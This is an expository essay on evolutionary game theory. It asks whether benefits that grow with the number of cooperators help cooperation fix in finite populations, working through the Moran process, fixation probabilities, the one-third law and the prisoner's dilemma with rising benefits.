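# Can payoffs that rise with the number of cooperators favour cooperation in finite populations?

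## What it means for cooperation to be favoured in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when an individual's success depends on what others do. Individuals play a game with one another, and strategies that do better are passed on more often, through offspring or imitation. Cooperation has long been a puzzle in the field because a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else, while a defector gives up nothing and still receives what cooperators provide. In the standard model, the prisoner's dilemma, defectors always earn more than cooperators, and cooperation dies out.

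The standard model holds the benefit of a cooperative act fixed. Xu, Zhang and Xie (2013), in *Environment-dependent payoffs in finite populations*, asked whether cooperation has a better chance if the benefit grows with the number of cooperators in a finite population, where the descendants of a single cooperator can take over by luck. They found that it does not in the prisoner's dilemma. A benefit that rises equally for everyone reaches defectors as well as cooperators, so defectors stay ahead. Cooperation can gain if a cooperator receives part of what it produces, if each further cooperator in a small group adds more than the last, if the benefit depends on the number of cooperators among an individual's neighbours, or if cooperators make the whole population larger.

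### The prisoner's dilemma and two milder games

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The possible payoffs are R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for a defector who meets a cooperator, and S (sucker's payoff) for that cooperator. The order of these payoffs determines which game it is (Brown and Taddei, 2007, *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas*). The prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S.

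The simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, the donation game, has two parameters, a benefit b and a smaller cost c. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, explain it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood has a cost c for the donor and a benefit b for the recipient.

| Payoff to the player choosing | Other cooperates | Other defects |
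|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c | S = −c |
| Defect | T = b | P = 0 |

Defecting earns c more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so it is always the better reply. Yet two cooperators earn b − c each, while two defectors earn nothing.

In the snowdrift game, the benefit also reaches the cooperator. A snowdrift blocks the road, and two people in a car can each shovel or stay put. If both shovel, they split the work and earn b − c/2 each. A lone shoveller earns b − c, which is better than being stuck, and the one who stays in the car earns b. The payoffs are now ordered T > R > S > P, so each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

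Coordination games, of which the best known is the stag hunt, have R > T > P > S, so each player does best by doing the same as the other. In Iyer and Killingback's example, two people in a boat each get a benefit of b/2 if one of them rows and they arrive late, and 2b if both row and they arrive in time for a party. Each rower bears a cost c, with c between b/2 and 3b/2. The first rower adds b/2 to each person's benefit and the second adds 3b/2, so this is a two-player case of a benefit that accelerates with the number of cooperators.

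### Why defection wins in an infinite population

Imagine a population so large that chance averages out, and well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of cooperators. In the donation game a cooperator earns xb − c on average and a defector earns xb. The usual description of what follows is the replicator equation, under which the share of a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage:

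dx/dt = x(1 − x)(cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff) = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators die out whatever their starting share, and the average payoff falls as they do. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, each individual earns 3 when everyone cooperates, and 1 once selection has left only defectors.

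The same equation gives different results for the two milder games. With b = 3 and c = 1, snowdrift players settle at a stable mixture of 80% cooperators, since each strategy does better when it is rare. Coordination games have an invasion barrier, a share x* of cooperators above which cooperation has the higher payoff and below which defection does. For the rowers x* equals c/b − 1/2, so when c = b, rowing spreads if more than half the population rows and disappears if less than half does. A lone cooperator in an infinite population starts below any such barrier, so the equation predicts that cooperation will die out.

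A finite population differs from an infinite one in three ways. First, a strategy that earns less can still spread for a while by chance. Second, without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies. Third, individuals don't play against themselves, so if j of the N individuals cooperate, a cooperator can meet j − 1 cooperators and a defector can meet j. This third difference puts cooperators at a disadvantage, as the example below will show.

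### The Moran process, one step at a time

The usual model of chance and selection together is the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. At each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness. It produces an offspring with the same strategy, which replaces a random member of the population, possibly the parent. The population size stays constant, and j changes by at most one per step.

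If strategy doesn't affect fitness, a population of N = 4 with one cooperator and three defectors changes as follows. The cooperator reproduces with probability 1/4, and its offspring replaces a defector with probability 3/4, so the number of cooperators, j, rises to 2 with probability 3/16. A defector reproduces with probability 3/4, and its offspring replaces the cooperator with probability 1/4, so j falls to 0 with probability 3/16. With probability 10/16, j stays at 1. The probabilities of rising and falling are both 4/16 with two cooperators and both 3/16 with three, so j is as likely to rise as to fall at every count.

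Let φ_j be the probability that cooperators take over when there are j of them. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_4 = 1. Since the number of cooperators is equally likely to rise or fall by one, φ_j lies halfway between φ_(j−1) and φ_(j+1), which makes the four increments from φ_0 to φ_4 equal. They add up to 1, so each is 1/4, and a single newcomer takes over with probability 1/4. The same argument gives 1/N for any N. The result follows more quickly from a fact that *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) uses to define the neutral case: eventually one individual becomes the common ancestor of the whole population. If nothing distinguishes the N individuals, each has the same 1/N chance of being that ancestor.

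The fixation probability of a single newcomer is the probability that its descendants take over the population. This is ρ_C for a lone cooperator among defectors and ρ_D for a lone defector among cooperators.

Payoffs enter through fitness. A common choice is

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff,

where w, the selection strength, runs from 0 to 1. At w = 0 the game has no influence on reproduction, and at w = 1 fitness is the payoff. Most exact results concern weak selection, with w close to 0. Mathematical convenience is part of the reason. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, give the biological one, that many things besides a single game dominate an organism's fitness. In the replicator equation w alters only the speed of change, whereas in a finite population it sets the balance between selection and luck.

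With payoffs in play, the steps up and down are no longer equally likely. The ratio of the chance of a step down to the chance of a step up, call it γ_j, equals the defectors' fitness divided by the cooperators'. Here is the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, N = 4 and w = 0.1:

| Cooperators j | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff | γ_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.25 |
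| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.20 |

Defectors earn 2 more than cooperators, however many cooperators there are, although cooperating costs only 1. The other 1 is b/(N − 1), the payoff a cooperator loses because it has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has.

Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the fixation probability by the same reasoning about increments. Each increment of φ is now γ_j times the one before, so the increments stand in the proportions 1, γ_1, γ_1γ_2, and so on. They still have to add up to 1, which for N = 4 gives

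ρ_C = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + γ_1γ_2γ_3).

With the values in the table, ρ_C is 0.178, well below the neutral value of 0.25. The reverse probability, ρ_D, is ρ_C times the product of all the γ's, so ρ_D = 0.327.

If defectors earn more than cooperators at every number of cooperators from 1 to N − 1, then every γ_j exceeds 1, the denominator of the formula exceeds N, and ρ_C is below 1/N, whatever the population size and however weak the selection. A lone cooperator may still take over by chance, but it is less likely to do so than a newcomer with no disadvantage would be. For ρ_C to exceed 1/N, cooperators must earn more than defectors at some number of cooperators in that range.

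### Two tests of "favoured"

The neutral value 1/N is the natural benchmark. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) say in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* that selection favours one strategy replacing another if a single newcomer's fixation probability exceeds 1/N, and opposes it if the probability is lower. Wang and Su still use this test. From here on, "favoured" or "advantageous" without further comment means ρ_C > 1/N. This threshold is low, and in a population of 100, a cooperator that passes it may still fail to take over 98 times out of 100.

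The second test is whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* uses it for donation games whose benefit changes with the players' past behaviour. If mutations are rare, the population is nearly always uniform, and occasionally a mutant strategy takes over, changing the population from all defectors to all cooperators or the reverse. As Traulsen and Hauert explain, when ρ_C > ρ_D, the change to cooperation takes fewer attempts than the change to defection, so the population spends more of its time with all members cooperating. This assumes that cooperating mutants appear among defectors as often as defecting mutants appear among cooperators.

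The two tests agree if one strategy earns more at every number of cooperators. They can disagree if which strategy earns more depends on that number, because a newcomer's chance of taking over depends most on payoffs while its type is still rare, whereas the ratio of ρ_C to ρ_D weights every number equally. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a coordination game with R = 2.9, S = 1.8, T = 2.2 and P = 2. In a population of five, with fitness equal to payoff, ρ_C is 0.191 and ρ_D is 0.169. Both are below 1/5, so cooperation fails the first test, but it passes the second because ρ_C is larger than ρ_D. According to Traulsen and Hauert, under weak selection in large populations the tests disagree in this way for coordination games whose invasion barrier lies between one third and one half. The lower limit is the one-third law for constant payoffs.

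Neither test measures how long fixation takes, which matters in the snowdrift game. Selection there pulls the population back towards a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, and the average time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with N. In a large snowdrift population, a cooperator's fixation probability can be well above 1/N even though the population will, for practical purposes, never consist of a single strategy.

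### The result that started the inquiry

In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues showed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that a single cooperator playing tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can pass the first test. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Its rivals always defect. The payoffs per round are R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0.

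Suppose the game lasts ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. In a mixed pair, the tit-for-tat player loses the first round and defects from then on, so it earns 9 and the defector earns 14. The total payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, which makes this a coordination game. In an infinite population, tit-for-tat dies out if its frequency is below the invasion barrier of 1/17, or about 6%.

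A finite population can cross the barrier by chance. With w = 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player among nine defectors earns 9 on average and the defectors earn 10.4, so the number of tit-for-tat players is slightly more likely to fall than to rise at first. If it rises to two, however, they earn 11.3 each against the defectors' 10.9, and selection favours tit-for-tat whenever there are at least two such players. Nowak and colleagues' formula gives the lone tit-for-tat player a fixation probability of 0.152, about 1.5 times the neutral 0.1. A lone defector among nine tit-for-tat players has a fixation probability of only 0.019.

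The number of rounds needed depends on the population size, N. Under weak selection, Nowak and colleagues found that selection favours tit-for-tat replacing defection if the game lasts, on average, more than 3 rounds when N is large, 6.75 when N = 4, and 10.5 when N = 3. When N = 2, no number of rounds is enough, because the tit-for-tat player's only partner is also its only competitor and always earns a higher payoff.

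Nowak and colleagues concluded that natural selection can favour a reciprocal strategy starting from a single individual and that "no other mechanism is required". This is right for the case they treat, but that case already includes repeated interaction. When the game lasts ten rounds and reciprocators retaliate against defection, they do better than defectors once they are common enough, and chance can carry them past that threshold. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because defectors do better at every frequency of cooperators. A benefit that grows with the number of cooperators might be expected to create one, by making cooperation advantageous once enough individuals cooperate.

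### What a rising payoff can depend on

Whether payoffs that rise with the number of cooperators favour cooperation depends on which cooperators are counted. Xu and colleagues' model counts all of them. The benefit of a cooperative act is b(j) = p + qj, where j is the number of cooperators in the whole population and q is positive, while the cost stays at 1. One more cooperator anywhere therefore raises the benefit of every cooperative act, including those that benefit defectors. Xu and colleagues note that more cooperation makes cooperating more productive but also makes defecting more tempting.

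In many biological cases, payoffs depend on the number of cooperators in an individual's own group, which is a small part of the population. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, mention cooperative hunting and the enzymes with which yeast cells break down sucrose. In a public goods game, each cooperator in a group of n contributes c to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all n members. Hauert and McAvoy let r depend on k, the number of contributors. Within any mixed group, a defector still earns exactly c more than a cooperator, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a player who switches to cooperating raises k, which changes the return on every contribution, including its own.

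In a group of three with c = 1 and r(k) = k, a defector alongside two cooperators receives a third of a pool of 4, or 1.33. If it also contributes, the pool grows to 9 and its share to 3, which leaves 2 after subtracting the cost. Switching therefore raises its payoff, although the other two players gain more. In Xu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the benefit a cooperator provides goes entirely to its partner.

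On a network, individuals can meet different numbers of cooperators, because each plays only with its neighbours. In *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators* (2019), a cooperator receives R from each cooperating neighbour and S from each defecting one, while a defector receives T and P. With R = 1 and S = P = 0, a cooperator does better than a defector elsewhere in the network if it has more than T times as many cooperating neighbours. At T = 2 it needs more than twice as many, which is impossible in a large well-mixed population, where everyone meets nearly the same number of cooperators, but possible on a network, where cooperators can cluster. Wang and Su computed when selection favours cooperation in public goods games played in groups of neighbours, for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight individuals. Each network has a multiplication factor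 at which selection favours cooperation, except those in which everyone is connected to everyone else.

In all of these models, payoffs respond immediately to the current number of cooperators. Brown and Taddei point out that many benefits outlast the act that produced them, so defectors can benefit for a time from earlier cooperation.

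## The condition for an advantage when payoffs change with the number of cooperators

The exact formula for ρ_C depends on the fitness ratios γ_j, one for each number of cooperators j. Its derivation does not require the payoffs behind γ_j to be the same at every j, so the formula also covers payoffs that change with the number of cooperators. But it is a sum of long products, which makes the effect of a rising benefit hard to see. When selection is weak, the products reduce to sums and a much simpler condition follows.

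### From the exact formula to a weighted sum

Let F(j) be the average payoff of a cooperator and G(j) that of a defector when j individuals cooperate. Call the difference F(j) − G(j) the cooperators' lead, which may be negative. For a population of any size, the formula is

ρ_C = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1)), where γ_j = [1 − w + wG(j)] / [1 − w + wF(j)].

Traulsen and Hauert expand it for constant payoffs, and the same steps work for any others. If w is close to zero, γ_j is approximately 1 − w[F(j) − G(j)]. Multiplying the first k of these factors, and dropping terms in w² and higher, gives 1 minus w times the sum of the first k leads. The lead at j = 1 appears in all N − 1 of the products, the lead at j = 2 in all but the first, and the lead at j = N − 1 only in the last. In general the lead at j appears N − j times. The denominator is therefore N minus w times the sum of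 (N − j)[F(j) − G(j)], and dividing it out gives

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × Σ (N − j)[F(j) − G(j)], summed over j = 1, …, N − 1.

Weak selection favours cooperation if this sum is positive and opposes it if negative. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and N = 4, defectors earn 2 more than cooperators whatever the number of cooperators, so the sum is 3(−2) + 2(−2) + 1(−2) = −12. At w = 0.1 the estimate is 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175, and the exact value is 0.178.

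The estimate is less accurate when payoffs are large. For ten rounds of tit-for-tat in a population of ten, again with w = 0.1, the estimate is 0.262 and the exact value is 0.152. Payoffs in that game run up to 30, so w = 0.1 is not weak selection. The estimate is still on the correct side of 1/N, but its size is unreliable.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, obtain the same expression for a population that learns by imitation, so it does not depend on individuals being born and dying one at a time. In their model, a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with someone else's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other earns more. The weight in their version is the number of residents, the individuals who still play the strategy being invaded, which is N − j for an invading cooperator.

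### Why low counts weigh more

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain the weight by how often an invasion passes through each count. Suppose strategy makes no difference to reproduction, and follow the population from a single newcomer until its descendants have either died out or taken over. On average the process spends N/j steps at count j. Many of these steps change nothing, because a defector replaces a defector or a cooperator replaces a cooperator. The payoff difference matters only in steps where one type replaces the other. These make up a fraction 2j(N − j)/N² of the steps at count j, so their average number is

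(N/j) × 2j(N − j)/N² = 2(N − j)/N.

For a population of ten the numbers are:

| Cooperators j | Average steps spent at j | Steps that change the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The last column is proportional to N − j, the weight in the expansion. Low counts get more weight because few invasions get past them. A neutral newcomer's line reaches j members with probability 1/j, so in a large population nine lines out of ten die out before they reach ten members. Payoffs at higher counts don't affect those lines.

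Selection alters how often the process visits each number of cooperators, but Ohtsuki and colleagues show that, to first order in w, this doesn't affect the result. Under weak selection, for every population size, ρ_C therefore exceeds 1/N exactly when cooperators earn more than defectors on average over the steps that change the number of cooperators.

### The one-third law

Now let the payoffs R, S, T and P be constant. Since individuals don't play against themselves, the averages are

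F(j) = [R(j − 1) + S(N − j)]/(N − 1) and G(j) = [Tj + P(N − j − 1)]/(N − 1).

Putting these into the weighted sum gives the condition that Nowak and colleagues found for a population of any size:

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

When N is large, the subtracted and added constants hardly matter, and the condition becomes

R + 2S > T + 2P.

Most of the literature calls the four payoffs a, b, c and d and writes this condition as a + 2b > c + 2d. Divided by three, the left side is a cooperator's payoff in a population where one third cooperate, and the right side is a defector's payoff in the same population. The condition is called the one-third law. In a coordination game, it is equivalent to an invasion barrier x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P) below one third. In the donation game, where b and c instead denote the benefit and cost of cooperation, it would require b − 3c > b, which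 is impossible.

Ohtsuki and colleagues trace the number one third to the opponents that individuals meet. In a population of ten, counting only the steps that change the number of cooperators, cooperators make up 8 of every 27 opponents a cooperator meets and 11 of every 27 a defector meets. In a population of 100, the figures are 98 and 101 of every 297. As N grows, both shares approach one third, so either type meets defectors twice as often as it meets cooperators. One third is the average frequency over an invasion that usually fails early and occasionally ends in takeover, so the population need not spend any particular length of time near it.

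Population size can matter even when the law holds. Tit-for-tat against unconditional defection, with four rounds and payoffs per round of 3, 5, 1 and 0 as before, has R = 12, S = 3, T = 8 and P = 4. It satisfies the large-population condition, 18 against 16, but the exact condition holds only from N = 10 upwards. With three rounds, the two sides of the large-population condition are equal at 13. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, showed that in such a tie the terms that drop out for large N determine the result, and selection favours the newcomer only if S exceeds T. Selection therefore does not favour tit-for-tat here, because it earns less than its opponent in every mixed pair.

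In *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2018) list the models for which other researchers have proved the law. These include the Moran process, the Wright–Fisher process (in which a new generation replaces the whole population at once), and a broad class of models in which all individuals are interchangeable apart from their strategies. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) describes exceptions among both Moran and imitation processes.

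According to Ohtsuki and colleagues, the law also makes experiments easier. Measuring a fixation probability directly would take a number of repeated invasions on the order of the population size, but applying the law takes only one comparison of the two types, in a large population where one third carry the trait.

### Payoffs that rise by a fixed amount per cooperator

Xu and colleagues replaced the four constants with payoffs that are linear in the number of cooperators: R(j) = R_0 + R_1 j, and likewise for S, T and P. They then averaged the payoffs over an invasion with the weights that Ohtsuki and colleagues had found. The average payoff of a cooperator comes out as (A2 N² + A1 N + A0)/[6(N − 1)], and that of a defector as the same expression with B in place of A. The coefficients are:

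| Coefficient of | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| N² | A2 = R_1 + S_1 | B2 = T_1 + P_1 |
| N | A1 = 2R_0 + 4S_0 − R_1 + S_1 | B1 = 2T_0 + 4P_0 + T_1 − P_1 |
| 1 | A0 = −4R_0 − 2S_0 − 2R_1 | B0 = 2T_0 − 8P_0 − 2P_1 |

The fixation probability is then

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/12N) × [(A2 − B2)N² + (A1 − B1)N + (A0 − B0)].

In a large population, N² outweighs N and N outweighs 1, so the coefficients are compared in that order. Selection favours cooperation if A2 > B2 and opposes it if A2 < B2. If A2 and B2 are equal, the outcome depends on A1 and B1, and if those are also equal, on A0 and B0. With constant payoffs, A2 and B2 are both zero, and the condition reduces to 2R + 4S > 2T + 4P, which is again the one-third law.

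The starting payoffs R_0, S_0, T_0 and P_0 don't appear in A2 or B2. Xu and colleagues explain that during much of a successful invasion in a large population, j is so high that R_1 j is far larger than R_0. In their applications, the result depends heavily on which payoffs rise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a benefit that grows with j raises R and T equally, so A2 equals B2 and the outcome depends on comparing A1 and B1, which goes against cooperation. In the snowdrift game, the growing benefit also raises S, which makes A2 twice B2.

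### What happens to the benefit as the population grows

This ordering is a problem because the benefit grows with N. If Xu and colleagues' benefit b(j) = p + qj has p = 2 and q = 0.01, an act of cooperation in a fully cooperative population yields a benefit of 3 when N is 100, 102 when N is 10,000, and 10,002 when N is a million. Letting N grow therefore changes the game as well as removing the small corrections that come from finite size. When N is large enough for A2 and B2 to determine the outcome, the cost of cooperating is negligible compared with the benefit, unless the rise in benefit cancels out between the two strategies.

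A variation on the donation game shows how the two effects combine. Take b = 3 and c = 1, so that R_0 = 2, S_0 = −1, T_0 = 3 and P_0 = 0, and let only the reward for mutual cooperation rise, by 0.01 for each cooperator in the population. Then A2 exceeds B2 by 0.01, which implies that selection favours cooperation in a large population. The whole expression in square brackets is 0.01N² − 6.01N − 12.02, which is negative up to N = 602 and positive from N = 603. If the reward rises by only 0.001 per cooperator, the expression becomes positive at N = 6,003. In both cases, the reward at that population size is about 6 higher when everyone cooperates than when nobody does. Whether selection favours cooperation in this game depends on the total rise across the population, and a fixed rise per cooperator can produce any total if the population is large enough.

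Weak selection also becomes a more demanding assumption. The expansion is valid only if w times the sum of the leads over all counts is small. This sum grows in proportion to N when payoffs are constant, but generally grows like N² when payoffs themselves grow in proportion to N. A selection strength that is weak in a population of 100 may therefore be far from weak in one of 10,000.

The remedy is to let payoffs depend on the share of cooperators, x = j/N. Write R(x) = R_0 + R′x, and similarly for the other three, so that R′ is the total rise in the reward between a population without cooperators and one made up entirely of them. This total is now the same at every population size. In Xu and colleagues' notation R_1 equals R′/N, which moves the rising part of the payoffs from the N² row of the table to the N row, where the starting payoffs are. For large N the condition becomes

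R_0 + 2S_0 + (R′ + S′)/2 > T_0 + 2P_0 + (T′ + P′)/2.

The condition now depends on the starting payoffs and the rises together, and a small rise can no longer outweigh a large cost merely because the population is big. In the example above, the condition is 2 − 2 + R′/2 > 3, or R′ > 6, which agrees with the turning points at 603 and 6,003.

It may seem odd that the starting payoff S_0 counts twice as much as R_0 while the rises S′ and R′ count equally. A cooperator meets defectors twice as often as it meets cooperators, but it does so mostly while cooperators are rare and a payoff that depends on x has not yet risen far. Weighted over an invasion, the average frequency of cooperators at the moment when two of them meet is one half. When a cooperator meets a defector it is one quarter. The condition can therefore also take the form

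R(1/2) + 2S(1/4) > T(1/2) + 2P(1/4).

Whether payoffs should depend on the share or the number of cooperators depends on how the benefit arises. Yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, and the benefit depends on the enzyme's concentration. At a given cell density, that concentration depends on the share of cells that produce the enzyme and hardly at all on the size of the culture, so a payoff that depends on x is natural. A fixed rise per cooperator would suit a benefit to which each cooperator adds something everyone can use in full, such as a piece of information. Even then, the rise must eventually level off, and a result that relies on N going to infinity is doubtful beyond that point.

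### Why no single frequency determines the outcome

The form with R(1/2) and S(1/4) already involves two frequencies, and neither of them is one third. When payoffs depend on x in an arbitrary way, the weighted sum becomes an integral for large N, and selection favours cooperation if

∫ 2(1 − x)[F(x) − G(x)] dx > 0, with x running from 0 to 1.

Here 2(1 − x) is the weight N − j again, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Ohtsuki and colleagues derive this condition in an appendix to their paper on the one-third law. Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2018), in *Fixation probabilities and hitting times for low levels of frequency-dependent selection*, prove it for the continuous process that the Moran model approaches as the population grows. Their result also gives the averages of x, x² and x³ under this weight, which are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10.

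These averages explain why the one-third law holds for constant payoffs and why it can fail when payoffs change. With constant payoffs, the lead F(x) − G(x) is linear in x, so its average equals its value at the average x, which is 1/3. This is generally not true when the lead is curved. For example, the average of x² is 1/6, but the square of 1/3 is 1/9, so evaluating the payoffs only at x = 1/3 underestimates what cooperators gain at high frequencies.

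In the modified donation game, where only the reward for mutual cooperation rises, cooperators' lead over defectors is −1 + R′x², where x is the share of cooperators. Suppose R′ is 7.5. When one third of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.17 less than defectors, and the invasion barrier is at 37%. The weighted average of the lead is −1 + 7.5/6 = 0.25, so selection favours cooperation, although by the one-third law it would be at a disadvantage. The law can also be wrong in the other direction. If the lead is −1 + 6x − 7.5x², cooperators earn more than defectors whenever their share is between 24% and 56%, and 0.17 more when it is one third. But the weighted average is −0.25, so selection opposes cooperation.

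The more sharply the gains from cooperation concentrate at high frequencies, the higher the invasion barrier that a single cooperator can have and still be at an advantage. For leads of the form −1 + kxᵐ:

| Lead of cooperators | Selection favours cooperation if | Invasion barrier at that k |
|---|---|---|
| −1 + kx | k > 3 | 33% |
| −1 + kx² | k > 6 | 41% |
| −1 + kx³ | k > 10 | 46% |

The barrier can be higher only because the gains beyond it are larger, and k has to rise from 3 to 10 to provide them. Gains at high x count for little under the weight 2(1 − x), but for more in the comparison of ρ_C with ρ_D, which weights all frequencies equally. The average of x² is then 1/3, and the modified donation game needs a total rise of only 3 for ρ_C to exceed ρ_D, compared with 6 for ρ_C to exceed 1/N. If the rise is between 3 and 6, cooperation spreads more easily than defection but less easily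 than a neutral trait.

Curved leads can arise even when payoffs do not change with the number of cooperators. Animals and many plants carry two copies of each gene, so the share of individuals who cooperate differs from the share of gene copies for cooperation. In 2009 Hashimoto and Aihara found that the critical frequency in such populations is not one third, and Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger derive both of their values from the integral. If one copy of the gene is enough to make its carrier cooperate, selection favours the gene when cooperators earn more than defectors with two fifths of individuals cooperating. If two copies are needed, the threshold is three tenths.

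The condition also depends on the initial share of cooperators, x_0. When the cooperators' lead is linear in their frequency, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger show that they must be ahead at a frequency of (1 + x_0)/3 for their probability of taking over to exceed x_0, the probability for a neutral group of the same size. Cooperators must therefore be ahead at 37% if they start as a tenth of the population, and at 50% if they start as half.

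Games in larger groups usually produce curved leads, because the chance of finding several cooperators in one group depends on powers of x. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010) reports that the one-third law fails for games with more than two players, and that the condition replacing it has no direct connection with the frequency at which the two strategies earn the same. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), a review, has the condition in terms of payoffs. Let g_k be what an individual gains by cooperating instead of defecting when k of the other n − 1 members of its group cooperate. In a large population, selection favours cooperation if

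n g_0 + (n − 1) g_1 + … + 2 g_(n−2) + g_(n−1) > 0.

The weights fall by one with each additional cooperator, and for n = 2 they are the familiar 2 and 1. In a three-player public goods game with c = 1 and a multiplication factor equal to the number of contributors, a player who switches to cooperation loses 2/3 if neither other player contributes, breaks even if one does, and gains 2/3 if both do. The loss and the gain are equal in size, but the weights are 3, 2 and 1, so the weighted sum is −4/3 and cooperation is at a disadvantage.

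The one-third law gives the right answer in this game. Hauert and McAvoy let the multiplication factor rise linearly from r_1 with one contributor to r_n with n. The gain from switching is then linear in the number of other contributors, and averaging over randomly formed groups makes the lead linear in x. For large N their condition is 2r_n + r_1 > 3n, which is equivalent to an invasion barrier below one third. In the three-player game the left side is 7 and the right side is 9, so the condition fails, and the barrier is at one half. The law requires a linear lead, which payoffs that vary can still produce. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of fitness functions, with the one-third law as the case in which the difference between the logarithms of the two fitnesses is linear in x.

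## The negative answer: a benefit that rises for everyone

One example is Xu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with N = 100, c = 1 and b(j) = 2 + 0.1j, where j is the number of cooperators in the whole population. An act of cooperation yields a benefit of 2.1 when there is one cooperator and 12 when everyone cooperates. In that case each individual earns 11, compared with 1 if the benefit had stayed at 2. Selection still opposes cooperation, and under weak selection it does so slightly more than if the benefit had not grown.

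### What each type earns

The average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector are

F(j) = b(j)(j − 1)/(N − 1) − c and G(j) = b(j)j/(N − 1),

so the cooperators' lead is

F(j) − G(j) = −c − b(j)/(N − 1).

A cooperator and a defector receive the same b(j) from every cooperator they meet, so nearly all of the benefit cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. But the cooperator also loses c and has one fewer cooperator to meet, since it cannot meet itself. Its lead over the defector is therefore negative at every j. This holds whether the benefit rises in a straight line, accelerates, levels off or jumps at a threshold, as long as b(j) is positive.

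For the example above, the payoffs are:

| Cooperators j | Benefit b(j) | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −1.00 | 0.02 | −1.02 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 2.46 | 3.54 | −1.07 |
| 99 | 11.9 | 10.78 | 11.90 | −1.12 |

Both types gain almost 12 between the first row and the last, while the gap between them hardly moves.

The second part of the gap, b(j)/(N − 1), would exist even if cooperating were free. Taylor and colleagues give an example in which players earn 3 when they meet a helpful type and 1 when they meet an unhelpful type, whatever their own strategy. In an infinite population the two strategies do equally well. In a finite population with fitness equal to payoff, the fixation probability is exactly half the neutral value for the helpful type and one and a half times the neutral value for the unhelpful type, at every population size.

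### Why neither luck nor population size helps

Cooperators earn less than defectors whatever the number of cooperators, so every fitness ratio γ_j in the exact formula exceeds 1 and ρ_C is below 1/N, as in the donation game. For a lone defector the ratios are inverted, so ρ_D exceeds 1/N and cooperation fails both tests.

This holds at every N and for any strength of selection, as long as fitness stays positive. If fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, a lone cooperator that earns −1 has negative fitness when w is above one half. Hauert and McAvoy avoid this problem by setting fitness to e^(w × payoff), which is positive for any payoff.

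Their version also gives a ceiling on ρ_C. Each ratio γ_j is then e^(w[c + b(j)/(N − 1)]), which is at least e^(wc), and summing the resulting geometric series gives

ρ_C < (e^(wc) − 1)/(e^(Nwc) − 1).

The benefit does not appear on the right-hand side, so no benefit function, however steep, can raise a single cooperator's fixation probability above this ceiling. With N = 100 and c = 1, the ceiling is 0.0095 at w = 0.001, 0.0058 at w = 0.01 and about five in a million at w = 0.1.

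Constant payoffs are easier to check. The lead is then a straight line in j, so Taylor and colleagues only need to check its sign when there is one cooperator and when there is one defector. If payoffs change with j, the lead can bend and change sign in between, so one has to check every count. In Xu and colleagues' game, one can read the sign at every count directly from the formula for the lead.

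Changing the rules of reproduction doesn't help cooperation either. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, compare six rules, which differ in whether birth or death comes first and in which of the two depends on payoff. Under all six, a strategy that earns more whatever the population's composition is more likely to fix than a neutral one in an unstructured population.

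### How much the growth costs a cooperator

Under weak selection, the effect of the growth has a simple size. Putting the lead for b(j) = p + qj into the weighted sum gives

ρ_C ≈ 1/N − (w/2N)[c(N − 1) + p + q(N + 1)/3].

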